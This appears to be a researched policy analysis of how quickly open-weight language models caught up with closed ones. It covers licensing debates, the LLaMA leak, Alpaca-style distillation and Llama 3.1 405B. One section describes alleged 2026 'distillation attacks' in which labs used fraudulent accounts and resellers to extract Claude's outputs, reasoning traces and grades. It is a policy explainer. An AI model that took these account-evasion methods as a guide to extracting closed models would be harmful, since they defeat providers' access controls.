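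They deliberately avoided the word "frontier" because, they noted, the frontier moves and a model behind it can still be dangerous. They assumed that only large technology companies, governments and well-funded start-ups could train the most capable models, and that advances at the frontier would come "nearly exclusively" from leading laboratories. But they did not estimate how long it would take for someone to publish an equivalent model.

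None of these proposals relied on a forecast that open models would trail by several years. The closest figure is the one to two years in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but that refers to replication by anyone, including companies that kept their copies private. Opponents of licensing were the ones who gave a figure of "a few years".

### Kapoor and Narayanan: a few years at most

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that falling costs would defeat any licensing scheme. They said malicious developers would not apply for licenses, so a government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. As training became cheaper, the government would have to monitor smaller customers in more countries. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a rule for only the most expensive models might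 be more feasible, but said it would "at most, buy a few years of time" before too many people could afford to train such a model.

They gave two examples of falling costs. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took 60 days on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly prices they quoted, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Assuming a bulk discount, they put the cost at under $1 million.

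Falcon was not as good as GPT-4, so its price doesn't show what a GPT-4 equivalent would have cost. In the other example, the cost halved about every 15 months. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million model would take eight and a half years to fall to $1 million. At the faster rate for GPT-3, it would take about four and a half. "A few years" was therefore a reasonable guess, though perhaps a little short, for how long it would take before a small company could afford to match the best models of 2023.

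The open-weight lag was much shorter than early governance proposals assumed because one rich developer willing to publish its model's weights could close it, even if small companies couldn't afford to train a comparable model. Open-weight models matched GPT-4 in a little over a year, long before training a model that capable became cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that licensing would not delay open-weight models for long, but falling costs were only part of the reason.

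Proponents could answer that a delay of a few years would be worth having. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends holding back dangerous models to give society time to prepare. The two sides disagreed less about whether capabilities would spread than about what could be done before they did, and how much the delay would harm competition. How much can be done in that time depends heavily on the kind of danger. Companies can fix many software flaws within months if they know about them, while screening orders at every DNA manufacturer requires new rules and cooperation between countries.

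### Howard: the danger of concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, raised a more basic objection to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a person who fully controls a general-purpose model won't use it to do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. Enforcing safety would therefore require keeping the model itself from the public and offering a restricted service instead. People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would hold an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

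He expected such an advantage to be unstable, because anyone who wanted power would try to steal the weights or join the companies that had them, and others would pay to build their own models. He put the cost of a GPT-4-class model at about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies and most governments could afford. If he was right, there were thousands of possible developers even in 2023. That number is somewhat too high, because it ignores the shortage of chips and experienced engineers, which Cottier had found to matter for GPT-3. Even so, the claim that few could pay often reflected how few had chosen to pay so far.

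Howard also thought volunteers could get around limits on compute by pooling their home computers. He cited projects such as Folding@home as precedents, but had no example of a leading language model trained this way.

He wrote that, as of July 2023, the best open models were about as good as the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones and not as good as GPT-4 or Claude, but he made no forecast about the lag. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses of AI and require disclosure, but not to regulate the development of models. He argued that open release would let many more people find flaws and build defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise warned that if thousands of products relied on one company's model, they would all share its weaknesses, and that licensed companies could shape public opinion and their own regulation.

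Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that industry might capture the regulator. In response, they proposed enforcing competition law, subsidizing small developers' compliance costs, and giving the public wide access to models that posed little risk. These measures deal with market power but don't fully address Howard's objection that employees of a few companies would control an unrestricted version of a powerful technology that nobody else could have.

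*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* replies more directly that publishing weights helps outsiders adapt a model to new uses but doesn't give them the chips, data and staff to build the next one. Publishing can also strengthen the original developer, which gets free improvements and a pool of recruits who already know its tools. The paper favors putting the companies themselves under more public control, for example through citizens' assemblies or oversight boards with democratically chosen members. Schuett and colleagues likewise say that "democratizing AI" does not mean that developers should publish their frontier models.

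This reply assumes that only a handful of companies will ever be able to afford to train a frontier model, in which case they stay in control of development even if one of them publishes its model. If several dozen can afford it, and some of them build on what others publish, open weights do spread control over development, as Howard hoped, but they also spread the ability to do harm.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that flaws in AI models are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. Programmers can usually fix a software bug completely and send the patch to every user. Flaws in a model are harder to find and correct, and users who like what an unsafe version lets them do have a reason not to update. The paper tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable models would tend to favor attackers.

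### Which premises each proposal needed

The proposals depended on the three premises to different degrees:

| Proposal | Few can pay for training | Weights stay closed | Delay before copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Needed, and listed as an uncertainty | Needed for dangerous models; a license would enforce it | Needed; copies usually came within 1 to 2 years |
| OpenAI | Needed, so that inspectors can find large projects | Not needed below the threshold | No figure |
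| Amodei | Not needed for tests, but makes them easier to enforce | Needed for models that fail the tests | No figure; 2 to 3 years is when he expected the danger |
| Center for AI Policy | Needed, so that licensing is practical | Needed for models better than Llama 2 | Little needed if the ban works |
| *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* | Assumed | Needed at first for dangerous models | Long enough to build defenses; no figure |

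A duty to test and report depends least on a long lag. A government that knows what a leading model can do has some warning of what is coming, even if an open equivalent appears three months later. Amodei's tests and the reporting rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* are therefore useful even when the lag is short. But testing can't keep a capability from spreading unless every developer able to match it faces the same rule.

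Licenses and bans meant to keep a capability out of circulation fail if even one capable developer publishes it, whether after a week or a year. In 2023 the developer most likely to do so was Meta, an American company that Congress could have regulated. A plan that relied only on US law could therefore have looked workable as long as no foreign developer was close behind, but people already disagreed about whether Chinese developers were.

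Anderljung and colleagues worried that companies might move to countries with weaker rules. They suggested regulating which models people in a country may use, since developers want access to large markets. This gives a government power over a company that sells a service to its citizens. It has much less effect on a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free, because people can keep sharing copies after the official download is blocked, and the rule does not apply to an attacker abroad.

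## LLaMA and Alpaca: copying a closed model through its outputs

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. As with OPT-175B, Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a license that barred commercial use. A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Users put copies on public code-sharing sites, and Meta responded with takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. By then people were passing the files directly between their computers over BitTorrent, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove.

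LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in its published tests. As of November 2022, Cottier had found no freely downloadable model clearly better than GPT-3. The LLaMA leak is therefore a reasonable end date for the lag behind GPT-3, about 33 months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had improved its own models considerably by then.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, thought the leak was worse than either a closed or an open release, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent Meta a letter arguing that it should have known the model would spread and asking whether it had considered offering researchers an API instead (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn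 of Misuse*, Senator Josh Hawley's office).

### How Alpaca worked

LLaMA could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. On March 13, ten days after the leak, a Stanford University group showed how cheaply that could change. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had trained on the answers of text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model. This is distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It took them three steps:

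1. They collected prompts. Starting from 175 instructions with answers written by people, they had text-davinci-003 write many more in the same style.
2. They recorded the teacher's answers. This produced 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers, for less than $500 in API fees.
3. They trained the student on the pairs. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

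In the third step, the student reads a prompt and tries to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts its weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

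When Google researchers introduced distillation for neural networks in 2015, the student learned from all the probabilities the teacher assigned, not just from the answer it chose. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Tanzania is" gives Dodoma 90% and Dar es Salaam 8%. A student trained on both numbers learns that Dar es Salaam is a plausible mistake. Someone using a closed model through an API usually sees only "Dodoma", so copying the model that way takes more examples to get the same information.

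The five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. But it seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital. The group took down its public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and Alpaca was for academic research only.

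The $600 didn't include the cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had already paid. Alpaca was therefore evidence that a good assistant is cheap to make once somebody has released a good base model, which is a model trained on a large body of text but not yet fine-tuned.

### Two readings of the same spring

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, drew a much stronger conclusion in a memo he circulated inside the company in early April, arguing that open models would overtake both Google and OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, saying that they disagreed with it.

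Sernau accepted that Google's models were still slightly better but thought the gap was closing "astonishingly quickly". His main reason was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by learning a set of changes to its weights that is up to several thousand times smaller than the full set. An update cost about $100, and anyone could share it or stack it on others. He expected many cheap improvements to small models to outweigh the advantages of a giant one, and advised against retraining models from scratch.

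He cited models such as Vicuna and Koala as evidence that quality was catching up. Vicuna cost $300 to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In more than half of the comparisons between ChatGPT and Koala, a model from the University of California, Berkeley, people preferred Koala or had no preference.

The group behind Koala then tested whether such ratings could be taken at face value. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from posted ChatGPT conversations on a wide range of subjects. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers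 as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The broad imitation data brought no improvement on MMLU, on the programming test HumanEval, or on Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Adding more of it didn't help and sometimes lowered the scores. A larger base model did raise them. The group also trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions:

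| Natural Questions score | No imitation data | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between it and the larger LLaMA model, while the much bigger collection of conversations widened the gap by 5.

The broad data did transfer style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list in 83% of cases. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who lacked expertise or time to check took fluent, confident answers for correct ones.

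Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to how models acquire knowledge. A model learns most of what it knows during its original training, on perhaps a thousand times more text than the imitation data, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. If the teacher's answer contains a fact the student never learned, imitating it trains the student to guess. The researchers concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating closed models.

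They had tested only small models and simple methods, and they noted that using the teacher to grade the student's own attempts might work better. Still, later developments fit their advice better than Sernau's. He was right that open models would come close to closed ones, but the models that later did so were large and trained from scratch.

### Copying the reasoning

The 2023 results came from training models on ordinary answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. A record of this work, called a reasoning trace, gives a student model much more to learn from than a final answer does, because it includes the intermediate steps and often corrections of mistakes.

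The best public evidence on how well this works comes from an open-weight teacher. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to fine-tune several smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts this at around 4 billion tokens, some 27 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions:

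| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model came fairly close to its teacher's performance. Epoch AI estimated that reaching the same MATH score without distillation would have taken orders of magnitude more training compute, while reaching the same GPQA score would have taken only several times more. Reasoning was therefore easier to copy than the 2023 experiments suggested, at least in mathematics and with a better base model. Broad knowledge remained harder to copy, and the smallest distilled models fell furthest behind the teacher on the difficult tests.

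Researchers in China were soon doing the same with closed American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

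### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

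Some of the alleged uses went well beyond Alpaca's method. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, producing something like a reasoning trace. It also had Claude grade answers against criteria. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error instead of by copying text. Using Claude as a grader is therefore close to the method that Gudibande and colleagues had left untested.

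Anthropic said the rapid advances of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it supports export controls on chips and argued that people were wrong to see Chinese progress as a sign that those controls had failed.

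In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model, but CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. According to Caixin Global (2026), they alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on data obtained through distillation, and that Moonshot had used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for K3. On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

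China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, state-run Global Times, 2026). The US agencies agree that distillation is generally legitimate but object to the false accounts and the evasion of restrictions, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

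Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. But using weights that their owners chose to publish is different from breaking a closed provider's terms. It is less clear whether breaking those terms is also illegal. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

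### How much of the catch-up depends on distillation

The accusations establish at most that distillation happened, and are much weaker evidence of how far it shortened the lag. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

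Even the amount of data is uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, or about 100 billion tokens. That would be 25 times what DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. The US agencies, however, spoke of "billions of tokens" for all six companies together, a much lower total unless they meant the phrase loosely. At 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude come to 1.5 billion tokens, too few to account for much of its progress unless it took far more from other models.

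Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April that the public evidence doesn't settle how much distillation helps Chinese companies keep up. She judged that it gives them a boost but is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they can follow so closely (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but obtaining a whole model would require stealing the weights.

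Anson Ho of Epoch AI roughly estimated whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. That describes some Chinese developers fairly well, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho doubted that such laboratories would invent better methods faster than the leaders, who have more chips for experiments and can pay staff more. Copying published ideas helps both sides, but distillation helps followers more. He guessed, with low confidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several without eliminating it.

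Ho said his evidence was thin. One example was Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training process, so he treated the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. Another was OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which it distills from its larger ones. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Ho also cautioned that distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use. If so, the usual indexes understate the lag.

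Reasoning across many kinds of task also requires reinforcement learning, which a follower must do itself. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they were mostly copying. The evidence favors Toner's view over the American agencies', though a several-fold advantage in compute would still be large.

### What restricting access would do to the lag

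A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of that advantage. Let k be the number of times more compute a follower would need without distillation, and g the factor by which the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls each year. A follower with a fixed budget that lost all access to closed models would have to wait until the cost had fallen by a factor of k:

extra lag in years = ln k / ln g

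The rates Amodei gave the Senate in 2023 imply that g is between 2.8 and 4. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third (k = 3), losing it would add 10 to 13 months to the lag. The four-month average that Epoch AI found for early 2026 would then grow to well over a year. If distillation saves only a sixth of the compute (k = 1.2), losing it would add about two months. Both estimates are probably too high, because a follower could raise its budget, and costs may fall faster now than they did in 2023.

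Cutting off access would be hard. Vicuna's developers didn't need an OpenAI account to get their data, because users had already posted it. A few billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a popular service produces, were enough for DeepSeek's smaller models. Followers can also learn from the best open-weight model, so one developer that gets around the restrictions and publishes its weights helps all the others. Kratsios argued in April that distilled models might fall behind as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. That could mean that distillation matters little or that the restrictions didn't work.

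If distillation matters little, tighter controls would mostly inconvenience paying customers. Toner warned that measures against distillation are likely to also flag legitimate use, and could divert resources from protecting model weights.

The surest restriction is to keep the strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers. Distillation then can't begin until wider release, so defenders have more time between when a capability is created and when it appears in an open-weight model. The published lag might not change, because it counts only from release.

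## Llama 3.1 405B: catching up with GPT-4 by spending as much

In July 2023, a month after the two senators wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, Meta released Llama 2 to the public under a license that allowed most commercial use. A year later it published Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that matched the original GPT-4. Meta used about as much compute to train it as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and probably more.

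### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Llama 2 was far behind the closed models of its day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared them on four tests from that period, covering school mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge. With the best score of the period on each test set to 100, the largest Llama 2 model averaged 39.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper of OpenAI's main models in 2023, averaged 75.7. Llama 2 mattered more for what it showed about Meta's policy. Fortune (2024) describes the release as a crossroads for the company and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

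Llama 3 followed in April 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), the larger version tied or beat Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then one or two months old, on several benchmarks. But Sonnet was the middle model in Anthropic's range, below Claude 3 Opus.

On July 23, 2024, Meta added a model with 405 billion weights, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual approximation for training compute gives:

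6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with the figure in Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and is almost 50 times the compute Meta used for Llama 2. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Meta used about 1.8 times as much. The GPT-4 figure is much less certain because Epoch AI inferred it from the likely hardware and length of training.

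Meta kept the model's architecture close to Llama 2's and preferred simple training methods because more complicated ones tend to be less stable and harder to scale. It credited the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and greater scale. Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, about a ninth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough idea of what it cost to train a model at this level. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly the same as Llama 3.1 405B's, and Amodei said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The full cost of reaching this level was higher, because a company also needs engineers, experiments and access to thousands of chips.

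Meta compared its new models with two later versions of GPT-4, one from January 2024 and GPT-4o from May:

| Test | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | GPT-4, January 2024 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 66.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
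| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 |
| Nexus (using software tools) | 56.7 | 58.7 | 50.3 | 56.1 |

Of the 16 tests Meta listed, Llama 3.1 405B beat the January version of GPT-4 on 14 and tied on one. It beat GPT-4o on nine. These are Meta's own results, but Llama 3.1 405B also reached the original GPT-4's level on WeirdML, an outside test that asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It did so more than a year after GPT-4 came out (*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*).

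The smaller Llama 3.1 model beat the January version of GPT-4 on 10 of the 16 tests. By the same approximation, training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4. But its scores partly depended on the larger training run, because Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones in the later stages of training.

### High cost did not keep the weights closed

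The proposals of 2023 assumed that only a few organizations could pay for a frontier model, and this was still roughly true two years later. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. They came from a dozen developers, which is more than a handful but far fewer than the thousands that Howard thought could afford to train one.

The proposals also depended on those few developers keeping their weights closed, but at least three of the dozen released theirs. In June 2024, Nvidia published Nemotron-4 340B, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta followed in July, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2 a day later. Epoch AI lists Mistral's weights as open for non-commercial use and estimates that the model took about as much compute to train as GPT-4.

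High training costs limit how many companies can publish a strong model, but whether those companies have a reason to withhold one depends on how they make money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so giving away the weights would undercut their main product. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter in July 2024 that selling access "isn't our business model", as Time reported.

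When he released Llama 2, Zuckerberg also gave a more public-spirited reason, that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress". In its Llama 3 paper, Meta said it hoped that publishing a flagship model would set off a wave of research and speed up the responsible development of artificial general intelligence. Meta may well have believed this, but the commercial reason better explains why Meta published and OpenAI did not. That reason also implied that Meta's policy could change if its business did.

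Open models appear to have put some pressure on closed developers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one AI model marketplace where customers switched between open and closed models as relative prices and capabilities changed.

Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of the training compute that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a threshold for licensing, but either version of their supplementary rule for open releases would have covered it.

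### Epoch AI's estimate of one year

In November 2024 Epoch AI published *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, which has the same title as the later analysis of 17 benchmarks. Cottier led the research, two years after his study of GPT-3.

His team compared hundreds of notable open and closed models released since 2018. They measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They also compared training compute, because it has usually been a good guide to ability.

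Cottier told Time that the best open model was about a year behind. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the scores of the first version of GPT-4. Özcan and colleagues summarize the results as a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Open-weight models also took 16 months to match GPT-4's training compute, since no open-weight model on Epoch AI's list had reached 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP before Llama 3.1 405B.

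The variation in lag between tasks matters as much as the average. If the average lag is one year, a government worried about one ability could have less than six months before open models catch up on it, or nearly two years.

Epoch AI's researchers described the lag as a window in which policymakers and laboratories can assess new capabilities before open models have them. A one-year lag would have been just enough for the 12 months of monitoring that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example. Elizabeth Seger, by then at the think tank Demos, told Time that if the gap widened, governments could concentrate on closed models, because anything dangerous would appear there first. If it narrowed, she said, they would have to think much harder about how to regulate open models, which no central entity controls.

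Seger's last point is true of a model once people have downloaded it. But before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024, the obvious entity to regulate was Meta itself, which has its headquarters in California.

### Sixteen months or 71 days

Raschka puts the same model's lag at 71 days. Both figures end on July 23, 2024, when Meta published the weights, but they start from different closed models.

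The 16-month lag is the 497 days between the release of the original GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and that of Llama 3.1 405B. But Llama 3.1 405B was better than the original GPT-4, and Raschka measures from the first closed model that was at least as good as Llama. His 71-day lag starts on May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. This implies that no closed model reached Llama's score on the index he uses in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

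Two more starting points are possible:

| Starting point | Date | Days until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | August 2022 | 715 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 497 |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | 141 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 71 |

The top row uses a figure from Cloutier and colleagues, who say that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Open weights of the same quality came out almost two years after that training ended.

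*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies Raschka's method to a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It finds that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, matched Claude 3 Opus after a lag of 9.8 months. V3 outscored every earlier open model, including Llama 3.1 405B, so a closed model had reached Llama's score by the time Claude 3 Opus was released. Llama's lag on this index is therefore at least 141 days, which is at least double its lag on the company's other index.

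For someone choosing a model in the summer of 2024, Raschka's figure of 71 days is the better measure of the lag. A government worried in March 2023 about something GPT-4 could do had closer to 16 months before anyone could download an equivalent. The wait may have been shorter for some tasks, because the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 came out three months before the 405-billion one and may already have matched the original GPT-4 on them.

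The two figures are so far apart because closed models improved slowly on these tests after GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues think OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster. With so little improvement, an open model that overtook GPT-4 could also score close to the newest closed models. If closed models had improved steadily through 2023, Llama's score would have matched an earlier closed model, and Raschka's method would have given a longer lag.

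Timing also explains part of the difference from Epoch AI's one-year estimate. Raschka's figure is for the day of release. Epoch AI published its report 104 days later, in early November, when the running lag on his index could have been as high as 175 days. That is still only half of Epoch AI's figure, and the rest of the difference comes from the choice of tests and comparison models.

Cloutier and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B a composite score of 86, above GPT-3.5 Turbo but well below GPT-4o's 95.5. They conclude that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, and that DeepSeek V3, with a score of 94.1, matched GPT-4o that December.

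The claim about GPT-3.5 Turbo is hard to reconcile with Meta's table, where Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model Mistral had released in April, beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on 11 of the 12 tests they share. The discrepancy probably arises because Cloutier and colleagues tested only a few selected models from each period. They also argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, but an earlier date for this first catch-up would make that trend less regular.

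### Llama 4, and relying on one company

In 2024, many people assumed that Meta's release policy would not change. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* described the company as committed to publishing the weights of its frontier models "for the foreseeable future", with some constraints. Time reported that Llama 4 was widely expected to be open too, and that it could shrink the gap further. Zuckerberg said he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry.

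Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, so the expectation about its policy was correct. But Özcan and colleagues say the models fell short of expectations while DeepSeek was closing the gap, and Cloutier and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two, as a setback for open models after DeepSeek's success in January. Özcan and colleagues also criticize Meta for not publishing an assessment of the models against its own safety framework, although the framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one.

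A still larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was in training when Epoch AI compiled its list. The preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Meanwhile, the closed developer xAI had used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, nearly nine times as much as Behemoth. Matching the leaders' spending, as Meta had done in 2024, had become far more expensive within a year.

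Meta's commitment also weakened. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the safety risks of superintelligence. By December 2026, Meta did not have the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, even among American companies.

People were right to predict that the lag would shrink, but mostly wrong about why. A forecaster who assumed in 2024 that the lag depended on Meta would have expected it to grow after Llama 4. Instead, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months by October 2025, and Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate was four months, though it measured both differently from the one-year figure.

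The lag depends on the best model that anyone publishes, so what matters is how many developers are close to the frontier and whether at least one of them is willing to release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that since 2023 the number of developers releasing open-weight models has grown faster than the number with closed ones. Suppose five companies can match a given closed model, and each has only a 30% chance of publishing its weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is:

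1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

With only one such company, it would be 30%. The decisions are not actually independent, because companies in the same country face the same laws, and a serious accident could make all of them more cautious at once. But one company changing its mind has much less effect when there are several others. Persuading or regulating Meta might have delayed an open GPT-4 equivalent for a while in 2024, at least if Mistral had gone along, but two years later it would have made almost no difference to the lag.

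## DeepSeek R1 and Qwen: catching up with less compute

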